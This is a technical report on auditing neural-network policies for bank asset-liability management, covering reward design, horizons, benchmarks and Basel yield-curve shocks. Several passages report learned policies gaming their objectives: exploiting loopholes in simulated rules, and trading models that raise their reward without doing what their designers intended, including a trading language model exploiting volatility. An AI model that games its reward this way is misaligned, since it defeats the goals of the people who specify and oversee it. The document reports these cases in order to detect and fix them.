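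Researchers have derived the optimal policy, meaning the best action in every state, for a few problems in finance. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, used one of them, a trading game in which a broker hedges its clients' orders. They first confirmed that the reward in their simulation matched the broker's theoretical payoff, which ruled out a wrong goal. Their better type of network came fairly close to the optimal policy without random client orders, but the networks stayed far from it when orders were random. A network of the same design could reproduce the best action in the simpler game when the researchers trained it directly on the answers, so lack of capacity was an unlikely cause. They traced part of the failure to the component that estimates the value of each action, which could not reliably rank similar actions.

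*Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both errors. The investor in the experiment wants high average final wealth with low variance. A common shortcut is to reward the gain and variance of each period separately, which leaves out any correlation between today's gain and later ones. The researchers trained policies on this shortcut and on a corrected reward, then measured how far each was from the known best policy.

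| Samples per situation | Distance with the corrected reward | Distance with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| 8,192 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

With little data, the two rewards looked almost equally bad because most of the error was learning error. With 64 times as much data, most of the error disappeared under the corrected reward, but a large part remained under the shortcut reward. If a policy's faults persist as training data grows, an auditor should therefore suspect that the network was given the wrong goal.

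Nobody knows the optimal policy for a whole bank, so the Swiss study used the fifteen-year policy as the benchmark instead, because it was sensible and could run on the same problem. A benchmark that outperforms the learned policy can reveal poor training, but a learned policy that beats the benchmark may still be far from optimal.

Tavakoli and colleagues also take the investor's instructions as given. Their method can check whether a reward matches those instructions, but it cannot check whether the instructions set the wrong end date. Even rewards that reproduced the stated objective almost exactly did not improve realised investment performance on 432 months of US industry returns.

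### Training long and using only the early decisions

Englisch and colleagues suggest setting the horizon far in the future and using only the early decisions. This suits a bank that has to retrain its network whenever its situation changes materially, because it may never reach the late decisions. A long horizon also lets long-term bonds mature within the simulation. If the bank trains to fifteen years and uses the first five, every ten-year bond it issues in those five years matures by the time the simulation stops, so the program counts the full cost of having to renew that debt at a bad time. With a five-year horizon, no ten-year bond issued during the simulation would mature before it stopped.

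The researchers compared only two horizons, however, so it is unclear whether fifteen years is enough. A treasury could train policies to 10, 15, 20 and 25 years and compare them over the first 60 months. If $x_t^{(T)}$ is the average interest rate sensitivity in month $t$ under a policy trained to $T$ years, the quantity to watch is

$$D(T)=\max_{t\le 60}\left|x_t^{(T+5)}-x_t^{(T)}\right|$$

The horizon is long enough when $D(T)$ is no larger than the difference between repeated training runs at the same horizon. The treasury should make the same comparison for the sensitivity gaps and the cash position, because two policies can have the same overall sensitivity but lead to very different balance sheets.

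A longer horizon makes training harder, because the software must trace the effect of an early decision through 180 monthly steps instead of 60, and the training signal weakens along the way. The scenario generator also has to stay credible over the longer period. Lengthening the horizon removes only the faults that a short horizon causes. Both Swiss policies, for example, borrowed more than they needed at the start, which the researchers attribute to the rising rates in most of their scenarios.

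Another option is to score interim results as well as the final one, as the ALM objective in Huang does. Englisch and colleagues considered scoring equity every year, which would count heavy losses even if the bank later recovered. They decided against it because it would still leave out everything after the last year.

*Deep-MacroFin* (2024), which uses neural networks to solve economic models, describes a way to remove the end date. The program solves the problem over a finite period, then solves it again using the values found for the first date as the values for the last date. It repeats this until behaviour at the start matches that of a problem with no end. A bank that copied this would need to estimate what each possible closing balance sheet is worth for its future business. Deep ALM does not learn such values, because it trains for one starting balance sheet and scores only the equity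 at the end.

### What the loss function rewards

The return target determines how strongly the policy avoids bad outcomes. Below a target $K$, the benefit of a small gain in final equity $E_T$ is proportional to $K-E_T$. Suppose equity starts at 10 and the target is about 12.17, or 4% a year for five years. A small gain on a path that ends at 11 counts seven times as much as the same gain on a path that ends at 12. With a target of 7% a year, or about 14.0, it counts only one and a half times as much. A higher target therefore makes the policy do less to avoid bad paths. Englisch and colleagues likewise warn that too high a target leads to unreasonable risks.

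A low target causes a different problem. The one-sided loss function removes the penalty for overshooting that led the early policy to destroy equity, but it doesn't reward gains above the target. If most paths reach the target easily, training does little to make the policy earn more.

Varying the return target and the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training improved the results, perhaps because it made the network explore more. However, the finished network barely responded to either setting. Englisch and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks did adapt to a risk-aversion setting, so this failure is not inherent in the method.

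A network that ignores $\lambda$ can only minimise the average loss over all the values of $\lambda$ used in training. Since $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty, this is equivalent to training with its average value, about 12.5. The researchers evaluated the policy at 3.5, so in effect they trained it with a penalty more than three times as heavy as the one they used to judge it.

The weights also understate how much the limit on minimum annual return can add to the penalty. Its weight is 0.002, compared with 0.2 to 2.5 for the regulatory limits, but the program measures a missed return in millions of francs and the other breaches as ratios. A liquidity coverage ratio of 100% instead of 105% adds about 0.10 to the penalty. Missing the return limit by CHF 3 million adds 0.03, and missing it by CHF 24 million, about the largest miss in the five-year tests, adds more than 1.2.

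This apparently minor limit shaped the whole strategy. Long-term bonds make equity swing more when rates move, which makes a bad year more likely, so the policy mostly bought short-term ones and bought more long-term bonds when the researchers lowered the weight. Even at the original weight, the five-year policy missed the return limit at least once in 20% of scenarios and the fifteen-year policy in 46%. Neither broke any regulatory limit in more than two of the 1,600 scenarios.

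Some early versions of the model also had loopholes that the learned strategies exploited, and others had rules so strict that they forced strange behaviour. One version, for example, did not let the bank borrow for less than three years, so the researchers added maturities of three months, one year and two years, and removed some old short-term debts from the model. They found such faults by training a policy and studying its trades together with the bank, and then changed the problem to fix them.

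An auditor can also find possible loopholes by reading the rules. In the published version, the bank pays out half of each year's profit as dividends, but the program measures final equity before the last year's dividend is paid. A franc of profit therefore adds half a franc to final equity if it is earned in year four and a whole franc if it is earned in year five. The program also doesn't check the minimum annual return in the last year. Both rules make it attractive to postpone profit and take more risk at the end, and they may contribute to the exposure in year five. They cannot fully explain it, because the fifteen-year policy changed its exposure three years before the end.

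Recent work on trading and hedging reports similar effects. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) warns that rewarding a single measure, such as total return, can lead to reward hacking, where a program raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. It proposes rewarding a weighted sum of several measures instead. *Trade-R1* (2026) argues that a reward for realised profit alone can teach a trading language model to exploit volatility. A weighted sum may help, but the weights are easy to misjudge, as the Swiss return limit shows.

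The choice of risk measure also affects how the network hedges. *Learning to Hedge Swaptions* (2025) trained networks to hedge options on interest rate swaps. Squared error, downside risk and the average of the worst losses each produced a distinct hedging style. A suitable measure can keep a policy hedging rather than speculating. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) subtracted a standard hedge from the learned one, as François and colleagues had done, and found no sign of speculation in the difference.

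### A procedure for auditing the goal

These findings suggest changing one part of the goal at a time. Before each run, the auditor writes down which way the policy should move and how large a change would matter.

| Change | Expected direction | Possible reason if it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the horizon | Early exposures stay about the same | The original horizon was too short |
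| Raise the return target | The policy takes more interest rate risk | A limit already dictates the exposure, or the network ignores the target |
| Raise the overall penalty weight | Breaches become rarer or smaller, and average equity may fall | Breaches are already rare, or the network ignores the weight |
| Lower the weight on minimum annual return | The policy buys more long-term bonds, and equity becomes more volatile | Another limit prevents it |

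The auditor should retrain the network for each change, because altering an input on a finished network may do nothing, as in the Swiss study. Each setting needs several runs to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of random starting weights. Testing the original goal and four changes, with five runs of each, requires 25 runs. If each run takes eight to twelve hours, as it did on a weak processor in the Swiss study, the total is 200 to 300 hours, or less on better hardware.

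The auditor then scores the policies on each other's goals where the simulation allows it. A policy that scores worse on its own goal than one trained for a different goal needs better training. If it scores best but does so with trades the treasurer would refuse to make, the loss function needs revising. Someone who knows the bank has to make that judgement, and should explain which consequence of the trades the loss function leaves out. Without that explanation, the treasury may keep rewriting the goal until the network reproduces the treasury's existing strategy.

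A numerical pass mark is harder to justify. Tavakoli and colleagues illustrate this with a tolerance of 0.001 for the improvement that changing any single action could bring. For one policy, the true figure in their simulator was about 0.0005, within the tolerance. But after 786,432 fresh observations, their test could show only that the figure was below about 0.005, so they called the result inconclusive. Their market had just two states, and their method assumes a policy that does not depend on the investor's current wealth. An ALM policy must respond to the current balance sheet, so a bank cannot yet use this test to certify one.

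## Comparing the strategy with simple benchmarks

When the best policy for a bank isn't known, the treasury can compare the learned policy with a simpler one on the same scenarios. The comparison shows whether the learned policy scores better, by how much, and where the two disagree. The disagreements are often more useful to an auditor than the scores. If the treasurer already understands the simple rule, only the departures from it need explaining: when the network borrows more than the rule would, at which maturities, and under which yield curves. A departure has a reason if it reduces a known exposure or keeps the bank inside a limit, but it needs more testing if it only raises the score in simulation.

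### Designing a fair comparison

The tester should run the network and the benchmark from the same starting balance sheet and on the same simulated yield curves, with the same trading costs, limits and tradable instruments, and score them at the same date. The tester should also tune the benchmark as carefully as the network, since a rule with badly chosen settings is easy to beat.

Using the same scenarios lets the tester subtract one result from the other, path by path. If $E_i^{\pi}$ and $E_i^{b}$ are final equity in scenario $i$ under the learned policy and the benchmark, the paired difference and the standard error of its average over $n$ scenarios are

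$$d_i=E_i^{\pi}-E_i^{b},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\pi^2+\sigma_b^2-2\rho\,\sigma_\pi\sigma_b}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_\pi$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the two results and $\rho$ is their correlation. The same rate movements tend to help or hurt both policies, so $\rho$ is usually high and much of the noise cancels. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.036 and 0.027 and there are 1,600 scenarios, as in the Swiss study. The standard error is then about 0.0011 if the results are unrelated and about 0.0005 if their correlation is 0.8. The individual differences also show how often the network loses to the benchmark, and under which yield curves.

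The strategy and the benchmark must also carry similar risk. A policy that holds more long-term bonds will usually earn more in a simulation where those bonds pay more, but the treasury could get the same gain by changing one setting of its old rule. The tester can vary that setting until the benchmark's worst 5% of outcomes are as bad as the network's, and then compare average equity. Alternatively, the tester can convert each set of outcomes into a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed result that a risk-averse owner would accept in place of the uncertain one.

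### Three fixed schedules for the Swiss bank

Englisch and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to write an algorithm that mimics a real treasury, because treasuries combine simple models with expert judgement. They instead built three simple strategies and optimised them by gradient descent, the same method they used for the network.

The equal split spreads new investments evenly over the 13 available maturities and new borrowing evenly over the 16. It learns only two numbers, which set how much the bank invests and borrows beyond replacing what matures. The constant allocation learns one mix of maturities and uses it every month. The time-varying allocation learns a separate mix for each month, or about 1,700 numbers over five years. All three replace maturing bonds by default, because the amount of the bank's existing bonds that matures varies from month to month, and strategies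 that traded a fixed amount each month did badly. None of them reacts to interest rates, so in any month each makes the same decision in every scenario.

The equal split creates a maturity mismatch because the bank can borrow at shorter maturities than it can invest. The average new investment runs for 9 years and the average new borrowing for about 7.5.

The researchers ran all the strategies on the same 1,600 validation scenarios. Below, equity figures are given as multiples of starting equity, and the penalty is the loss function's term for breached limits before it is multiplied by $\lambda$.

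| Strategy | Average equity | Average of worst 5% | Standard deviation | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five years** | | | | |
| Equal split | 1.107 | 1.006 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| Constant allocation | 1.124 | 1.069 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| Time-varying allocation | 1.133 | 1.080 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Network | 1.153 | 1.093 | 0.036 | 0.003 |
| **Fifteen years** | | | | |
| Equal split | 1.518 | 1.162 | 0.178 | 10.066 |
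| Constant allocation | 1.514 | 1.206 | 0.164 | 6.193 |
| Time-varying allocation | 1.716 | 1.348 | 0.172 | 0.067 |
| Network | 1.812 | 1.444 | 0.202 | 0.015 |

The network had the highest average equity at both horizons, but its lead depended heavily on the benchmark. Over five years it beat the equal split by 4.6% of starting equity and the time-varying allocation by 2.0%. Over fifteen years the leads were 29.4% and 9.6%. More than half of the improvement over the equal split therefore came from changing the allocation over time on a schedule that ignores interest rates. Comparing the network only with the equal split would greatly overstate what the bank gains by reacting to the market.

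Sampling error is too small to explain even the 2.0% lead. But the table covers only one trained network per horizon, so it doesn't show how much the lead would change with different random starting weights.

Englisch and colleagues conclude that the network earned more than the time-varying allocation with less risk, but whether it was less risky depends on the measure. They report the worst 5% of outcomes as a distance below each strategy's own average. Over five years, this distance was 0.060 for the network and 0.053 for the time-varying allocation, which makes the network slightly riskier by that measure. Its standard deviation was also a third higher. However, the table shows that equity in bad outcomes was higher under the network, and part of the network's wider spread came from unusually good outcomes, which the loss function does not penalise.

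A certainty equivalent can settle the matter for one assumed attitude to risk. The researchers also scored every strategy with a utility function for a very cautious owner,

$$u(x)=\frac{1-x^{-9}}{9}$$

where $x$ is final equity divided by starting equity. Average utility over five years was 0.079 for the network and 0.074 for the time-varying allocation. Solving for $x$ gives certainty equivalents of about 1.148 and 1.130. The network's lead shrinks only from 0.020 to about 0.018, so extra risk explains little of it. The same calculation fails at fifteen years, because this utility can never exceed 0.111 and both strategies score 0.110.

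### How often the strategies broke the limits

For the two networks, the researchers also counted the scenarios in which each limit failed at least once.

| Limit | Five-year policy: scenarios out of 1,600 | Worst value | Fifteen-year policy: scenarios out of 1,600 | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, at least 17% | 0 | – | 2 | 16% |
| Liquidity coverage ratio, at least 105% | 0 | – | 0 | – |
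| Net stable funding ratio, at least 105% | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Minimum reserve, at least 100% | 2 | 92% | 2 | 85% |
| Interest rate sensitivity, at most 8.5% | 1 | 9% | 2 | 9% |
| Minimum annual return, CHF 6 million | 321 | CHF 24 million short | 735 | CHF 54 million short |

The five-year policy missed the return limit by CHF 3.0 million on average and the fifteen-year policy by CHF 5.5 million, much less than the worst miss. The two policies missed the limit about equally often per simulated year.

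The benchmarks have no such counts, only penalties. Over fifteen years, the average penalty was 10.1 for the equal split and 6.2 for the constant allocation, but the worst 5% of scenarios account for about 97% of each average. Almost all of the penalties therefore came from about 80 yield-curve paths. Englisch and colleagues identify the return limit as the one that is difficult for simple strategies to meet over the longer period. A treasury comparing policies should look at those 80 paths individually, since the average penalty makes rare failures look frequent.

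The version with interest rate swaps raised average five-year equity to 1.173, with 1.111 in the worst 5% of outcomes. None of the benchmarks could use swaps, so this result combines the benefit of the network with that of a cheaper instrument. The network's swap trades were almost the same in most scenarios, so a fixed schedule of swaps might have earned much of the extra return. Such a schedule would have been easy to test.

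### Reading the network as a departure from its benchmark

The fixed schedule that the Swiss network adjusts is the time-varying allocation. The researchers built it this way to make training easier, because monthly trades can exceed CHF 1 billion and a network learns corrections more readily than amounts of that size. The design also helps an auditor. In month $t$ the network's investments are

$$a_t=\max\{0,\ \bar a_t+s_t\,d_t\}$$

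Here $\bar a_t$ is the benchmark's list of 13 amounts. The network outputs $s_t$, a number that can be positive or negative, and $d_t$, a list of 13 positive shares that add up to one. Borrowing works the same way with 16 maturities.

In any one month, the network can therefore add to the benchmark's investments or cut them, but not both. For example, it cannot buy more three-year bonds than the benchmark and fewer ten-year bonds. To shift from long to short bonds, it has to act over several months or rely on what the benchmark already buys. An auditor can start by plotting two numbers a month, one for investments and one for borrowing, against the yield curve and the bank's interest rate sensitivity.

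Some of the network's departure from the benchmark is the same in every scenario. Englisch and colleagues found that the network's median decisions differed from the benchmark's, so the network also corrected the benchmark's fixed schedule. An auditor can separate this correction from the network's reactions to events by averaging its trades for each month over all scenarios and running the averages as a new fixed schedule. If the new schedule does nearly as well as the network, the reactions add little and the treasury can use the schedule instead. This may well happen, because the researchers noticed that networks that had learned badly often made the same decisions in every scenario.

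The study lacks one important benchmark, a simple rule that reacts to the balance sheet and the market. Beating a fixed schedule shows that reacting has value, but not that it requires a neural network. A treasurer could turn the five-year policy's early ten-year borrowing into a rule with one setting: when the interest rate sensitivity passes a threshold, borrow at ten years until it is back to zero. The network's lead over this rule would better measure what its complexity adds.

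### Matching durations

Immunisation is the textbook example of such a rule. In the version named after the actuary Frank Redington, the institution holds assets worth at least as much as its liabilities, with the same duration but greater convexity. Convexity describes how duration changes as rates move. A small parallel shift of the yield curve in either direction should then not leave the assets worth less than the liabilities.

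*Application of deep reinforcement learning in asset liability management* (Wekwete, Kufakunesu and Van Zyl, 2023) describes an early test of a learned policy against this rule. A network trained to choose assets whose duration matches that of the liabilities came within 1% of the theoretical answer in 95% of cases. A conference presentation of the same work, *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Asset Liability Management* (Wekwete, 2024), gives results at horizons from 12 to 60 months and adds stress tests, in which 95% of outcomes were within 2% of the appropriate duration.

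These results are good evidence that the network learned its task, but they cannot show that it improves on immunisation. The network was rewarded for bringing the two durations close together, and immunisation already makes them equal, so the network could at best match it.

Wekwete and colleagues also report that the network's net portfolio was on average three times less sensitive to interest rates than one under a traditional strategy that rebalances weekly. Exact duration matching would leave almost no sensitivity to a small parallel shift in rates, so the traditional strategy must have drifted from its target between adjustments or aimed at it imprecisely. The treasury can test whether drift explains the gap by letting the duration-matching rule trade as often as the network and deducting transaction costs from both. If the gap closes, the treasury needs more frequent rebalancing, which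 does not require a network.

Immunisation is also several different benchmarks. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) compares three versions on Treasury yield curves. One matches duration and its higher-order relatives as closely as possible. Another matches the sensitivity gaps at individual maturities. The third, robust immunisation, picks the portfolio that loses least under the worst change in yields within a specified set. For a pension liability, underfunding after thirty days at the 95th percentile was:

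| Method | Underfunding at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Robust immunisation | 0.15% |
| Higher-order duration matching | 0.34% |
| Matching individual maturities | 2.27% |

A learned policy with underfunding of 0.5% would compare very well with the last method but poorly with the other two. The theory behind the strongest version assumes small changes in yields and fixed liability payments, which suits a pension schedule better than deposits that customers can withdraw. That version also failed to match a liability that paid out only after year twenty, because the liability's duration was longer than the longest available bond and a cap on leverage ruled out the remaining solutions.

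### Problems with a known answer

Where theory supplies the best strategy, a tester can measure how far the network falls short of it. Armstrong and Tatlow (2024), in *Deep Gamma Hedging*, did this for an option that a trader can hedge with the underlying share and a second option. Delta hedging uses only the share, while gamma hedging also uses the second option to offset the rate at which the required number of shares changes as the share price moves. When trading is free, gamma hedging becomes the best strategy as the time between trades shrinks.

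They trained networks on 256,000 simulated share-price paths with 1,000 trading dates each, and tested all the strategies on 100,000 paths. Some networks minimised the average hedging error, with the share's volatility known. Others minimised the largest error when the volatility could range from 0 to 30% and the average return was also uncertain. The errors below are in thousandths of the option's strike price. The middle column uses costs based on the market for the S&P 500 index (0.005% for the share and 0.25% for the option), and the last column uses 0.5% for both.

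| | No costs | Market costs | High costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average error** | | | |
| Delta hedging | 0.41 | 0.46 | 20.62 |
| Gamma hedging | 0.01 | 2.92 | 30.07 |
| Network | 0.57 | 0.58 | 2.83 |
| **Largest error** | | | |
| Delta hedging | 61.7 | 62.7 | 153.4 |
| Gamma hedging | 0.3 | 9.7 | 86.2 |
| Network | 4.9 | 7.3 | 16.0 |

In a simpler experiment with 40 trading dates and no costs, the network's positions looked like a gamma hedge on every chart. Armstrong and Tatlow take this as evidence that deep hedging can learn the optimal strategy. In the larger test without costs, however, the network's average error was 0.57 thousandths, 57 times that of gamma hedging. A learned hedge can therefore look right on a chart and still have a much larger error than the benchmark. Without the known answer for comparison, nobody would have noticed such a small error.

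At market costs, the network's average error of 0.58 was a fifth of gamma hedging's but 0.12 higher than delta hedging's, so whether the network appears to do well depends on the benchmark. Because the network could have copied delta hedging by holding none of the second option, at least 0.12 of its error came from imperfect training. A bank can use the same test without knowing the optimal strategy.

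The network did much better than the textbook hedges when trading costs were high, but the hedges were weak benchmarks in that case. They rebalanced on all 1,000 dates regardless of cost, whereas a trader would wait until the hedge had drifted far enough to justify the cost of trading. A fair benchmark would be a textbook hedge with such a waiting rule.

Huang's 2025 study does the same kind of test for a very small ALM problem. The state $x$ is the surplus of assets over liabilities minus a target surplus, and the institution chooses one number, $u$, to bring $x$ back to zero. The surplus moves according to

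$$dx=(Ax+Bu)\,dt+(Cx+Du)\,dW$$

where $W$ is random noise. The objective penalises squared deviations along the way and at the end. The optimal policy is linear, with a multiplier that depends on the market:

$$u=-m^*x,\qquad m^*=\frac{B+CD}{D^2}$$

Under any rule $u=-mx$, the average squared deviation grows at the rate

$$g(m)=g(m^*)+D^2(m-m^*)^2$$

so the cost of a wrong multiplier is easy to calculate. Huang drew $A$ between −0.05 and 0.05, $B$ between 0.05 and 0.15, and $C$ and $D$ between 0.1 and 0.2. At the midpoints, the best multiplier is about 5.4, and the average squared deviation falls to 53% of its starting value over one unit of time. With a multiplier of 10.4 it falls only to 92%, and with no action at all it rises to 102%.

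Huang ran seven methods, with the same random seeds for each, in 200 randomly drawn markets for 20,000 training episodes, then used paired tests to compare their average rewards over the last 500 episodes. Huang's method beat five of the other six methods at the 95% confidence level. It beat the sixth, a standard neural-network method called soft actor-critic, only at the 90% level. Two rules adapted from traditional finance ranked near the bottom.

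One of these traditional rules, a version of constant proportion portfolio insurance, also sets $u=-mx$. It would be the optimal policy with the right multiplier $m$, so its low score reflects bad tuning. The rule adjusted $m$ according to whether successive deviations had the same sign, without using the reward. Huang's method also had an advantage over the neural networks, because Huang built the correct linear form into it and the networks had to learn that form. This may explain part of its lead over them.

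Because the optimal multiplier $m^*$ is known, a tester could measure how far the learned strategy falls short of it. This would be a stricter test than checking whether the strategy beats six other methods. Huang proves that the learned multiplier converges to $m^*$ with enough training. In each of the 200 markets, the tester could compare the multiplier after 20,000 episodes with $m^*$ and use the formula for $g(m)$ to calculate how much performance is still missing.

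### A weak rival in the runoff case

The early runoff study by Krabichler and Teichmann reports the most striking gain and uses the weakest benchmark. After about ten minutes of training, the network's return on equity exceeded the benchmark's by more than 2% a year in the 10,000 test scenarios. They write that the strategy "does not involve extreme risk taking" and support this with a chart of final equity, but give no figure for tail risk. They repeat the comparison and the claim in the journal version (Krabichler and Teichmann, 2023).

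The benchmark put all cash above the required 10% into one-month bonds and sold its shares in equal steps over ten years. The learned strategy is meant to replace a different scheme, which is static and spread over six maturities. The simulation's old portfolio had followed that scheme until the start date, so continuing it would have been an obvious benchmark.

One-month bonds are also a poor match for these liabilities, which fall due after 3.75 years on average. At the start, assets were worth 100 and liabilities 86, leaving equity of 14. If rates fell by one percentage point, the liabilities would gain about 3 in value, more than a fifth of equity, while one-month bonds would hardly gain at all. The older, longer bonds in the portfolio offset part of this loss at first, but the benchmark replaced them with one-month bonds as they matured. Some of the network's advantage may therefore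 come from reducing a maturity mismatch that a competent treasury would never have allowed. That gain would be real and would also lower risk, but simple duration matching could achieve it too.

The network may also have earned more by taking more risk. Because equity is small relative to assets, modest changes in the portfolio are enough to produce the reported gain. An extra 2% a year on equity of 14 is only 0.28. If longer bonds yield half a percentage point more than one-month bonds, moving 56 of the 100 in assets into them earns that much. Holding 14 more in shares would also earn 0.28 if their expected return of 5% is two points above the short-term rate. But with a volatility of 18%, those extra shares would add swings of about 2.5 a year, or 18% of equity.

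A regression on the paired differences would help to separate these explanations. For each test scenario $i$, let $d_i$ be the network's final equity minus the benchmark's, $R_{S,i}$ the return on shares above that on one-month bonds, and $R_{B,i}$ the same for long-term bonds. The tester then fits

$$d_i=\alpha+\beta_S R_{S,i}+\beta_B R_{B,i}+\varepsilon_i$$

A large $\beta_S$ means the network beats the benchmark mainly when shares do well. A large $\beta_B$ means it does so when long-term bonds do well, which could reflect either a better match with the liabilities or a bet on falling rates. $\alpha$ is the average gain left after both effects. The fit is approximate because the network's holdings change over the ten years.

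New benchmarks would answer the question more directly. One could hold as many shares as the network does on average each month and keep the rest in one-month bonds. Another could buy bonds that mature roughly when the liabilities fall due and sell its shares on the original timetable. A third could combine the first's shareholding with the second's bonds. If the third benchmark earns the extra 2% with the same losses in the worst 5% of scenarios, the "hidden opportunities" are a longer bond portfolio and a larger holding of shares, and a treasury can adopt both without a network. If the network still does better, the remaining gain comes from how it responds to events, and the treasury should examine those responses next.

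## Testing the strategy on yield-curve scenarios

Yield-curve movements matter more to most treasuries than any other event. Scenario analysis can test how much equity the bank would gain or lose if the curve moved, or how the policy's decisions would change. A policy can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the fixed schedules that Englisch and colleagues used as benchmarks never react to interest rates, but such a schedule could still keep the bank's exposure small because the loans and deposits in their model hardly react to rates either.

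### Exposure and response

Let $E(y)$ be the bank's equity when the yield curve is $y$ and its loans, bonds, deposits and debts stay as they are. The interest rate sensitivity $S$ and the sensitivity gap $g_\tau$ at maturity $\tau$ are

$$S=\frac{E(y+1)-E(y)}{E(y)},\qquad g_\tau=E(y+e_\tau)-E(y)$$

where $y+1$ raises every rate by one percentage point and $y+e_\tau$ raises only the rate at maturity $\tau$. If the rate at each maturity changes by $\Delta y_\tau$ points, equity changes by approximately

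$$\Delta E\approx\sum_\tau g_\tau\,\Delta y_\tau$$

Suppose a bank has equity of 10, a gap of +1.5 at two years, a gap of −2.2 at ten years and no others. If all rates rise by one point, as in the parallel test, the gain of 1.5 at two years offsets most of the loss of 2.2 at ten. Equity falls by 0.7, or 7%, which is within the Swiss bank's limit of 8.5%. But if the two-year rate falls by half a point while the ten-year rate rises by one point, the bank loses 0.75 at two years and 2.2 at ten, a total of 2.95, or 29.5% of equity.

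A tester can also add up the absolute values of the gaps. If no rate moves by more than one point, this sum is the largest possible loss, which here is 3.7, or 37% of equity. It usually overstates the likely loss for a real bank with gaps at many maturities, because neighbouring rates seldom move in opposite directions. But it shows how much the bank relies on gains at some maturities to cover losses at others.

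With the balance sheet $b$ held fixed, the policy response to a movement $\Delta y$ of the whole curve is

$$r(\Delta y)=\pi(b,\,y+\Delta y)-\pi(b,\,y)$$

The tester should calculate the policy's response twice, first changing only the yield-curve inputs, then also recalculating every other input that depends on the curve, such as equity as a share of assets. If the policy responds only in the second case, it is reacting to the bank's condition rather than directly to interest rates.

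The Swiss network receives the yield curve compressed to three numbers, which blurs a change at a single maturity, so the change may have little effect on the network's output. Single-maturity changes are suitable for measuring the bank's gaps, but the tester should measure this network's response with broader movements, such as a rise in all rates up to five years.

Finally, the tester should convert the policy's response into changes in the gaps, because a policy can respond in the right direction and still leave the bank exposed for a long time. When the ten-year rate is 1%, borrowing 1 for ten years adds about 0.095 to the ten-year gap. The bank in the example would therefore have to borrow about 23 to close its gap of −2.2, which would take almost two years at 1 a month.

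### The six Basel shocks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, prescribes six standard yield-curve movements for the banking book, meaning the loans, deposits and other positions that a bank does not hold for trading. The version of its *Interest rate risk in the banking book* (2026) in force since 1 January 2026 gives three shock sizes for each currency. For the Swiss franc, they are 1.75 percentage points for a parallel shift, 2.5 for short rates and 2.0 for long rates. For the euro they are 2.25, 3.5 and 2.0, and for the US dollar 2.0, 3.0 and 2.25.

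The short-rate shock fades with maturity, and the long-rate shock grows with it. For the franc, at a maturity of $t$ years, they are

$$s(t)=2.5\,e^{-t/4},\qquad l(t)=2.0\,(1-e^{-t/4})$$

The steepener, which lowers short rates and raises long ones, is $-0.65\,s(t)+0.9\,l(t)$. The flattener does the reverse and is $0.8\,s(t)-0.6\,l(t)$. Applied to the bank in the example, the six shocks give these results:

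| Shock | Two-year rate (points) | Ten-year rate (points) | Change in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel up | +1.75 | +1.75 | −12% |
| Parallel down | −1.75 | −1.75 | +12% |
| Steepener | −0.28 | +1.52 | −38% |
| Flattener | +0.74 | −0.94 | +32% |
| Short rates up | +1.52 | +0.21 | +18% |
| Short rates down | −1.52 | −0.21 | −18% |

Supervisors must compare the largest of the six losses with 15% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, and review any bank above that threshold as an outlier. If Tier 1 capital equals equity, the example bank loses two and a half times the threshold in the steepener, although it passes the Swiss 8.5% limit. A bank exactly at that limit would lose about 14.9% of its equity in the parallel shock, so the limit is almost the same as the outlier test for parallel movements, but it offers no such protection in the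 four non-parallel scenarios.

The new sizes make a large difference. Before the revision, the franc shocks were 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and the example bank would have lost 20% in the steepener. Each jurisdiction has to adopt the change in its own rules. Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, planned to do so in a revision starting in 2026, according to its *Ex-post evaluation of Circular 2019/2* (2025). JD Supra's *EBA outlines medium to long term objectives of its IRRBB heatmap* reports that the European Banking Authority is to assess whether EU technical standards need updating.

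### Why an instant shock does not test a policy

The Basel calculation revalues the positions the bank holds today and involves no decisions by the policy. Two banks with the same balance sheet get the same result, even if one would start hedging next month and the other would double its exposure.

This limitation matters more because of how the Basel Committee chose the shock sizes, which its *Recalibration of shocks in the interest rate risk in the banking book* (2024) describes. For each currency, the Committee took daily interest rates from 2000 to 2023, calculated how far they had moved over each six-month period, and chose a size that only about one movement in a thousand exceeded. It then applied minimum and maximum sizes and rounded to the nearest quarter point. The shock therefore applies an extreme six-month movement all at once, whereas a policy that trades monthly would have had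 about six chances to react as rates moved.

The Basel Committee warns that static shocks may often be insufficient, and tells banks to consider how long they would need to reduce an unfavourable exposure. It also warns that simulations of future business depend on assumptions that are very hard to get right and can hide existing risks. A treasury needs both static shocks and simulations. The static shock measures the exposure that the policy has already built up, without counting what it might do later.

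To test the reaction, the treasury can spread each shock over six months of a simulated path and let the policy trade throughout. Let $y$ be the original path, $y'$ the shocked path and $a(y)$ the list of trades that the policy makes on path $y$. The value of reacting is

$$R=E_T\big(y',a(y')\big)-E_T\big(y',a(y)\big)$$

where $E_T$ is final equity. The first term lets the policy react to the shock. The second forces it to make the trades it would have made without the shock. $R$ should be positive on average over many paths, though it can be negative on any one of them, since a sensible hedge loses money when rates turn back. The tester should compare the penalties for breached limits in the same way, because some reactions protect the bank's liquidity at the cost of lower equity.

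Customers would also react to a change in rates. In the Committee's standardised calculation, a parallel rise in rates increases early withdrawals of term deposits by a fifth and reduces early loan repayments by a fifth. Both changes hurt a bank that funds long loans with deposits. The Swiss model includes neither, so running the shocks through the unmodified model would probably understate the loss from rising rates.

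### What the Swiss policies did on single paths

Englisch and colleagues looked closely at four of their simulated paths, two for each horizon.

| Path | What the policy did | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steepening (five years) | Invested almost nothing. Borrowed at three months and ten years in the first half, then borrowed very large amounts short-term | The three-year rate was too low to make bonds much better than cash |
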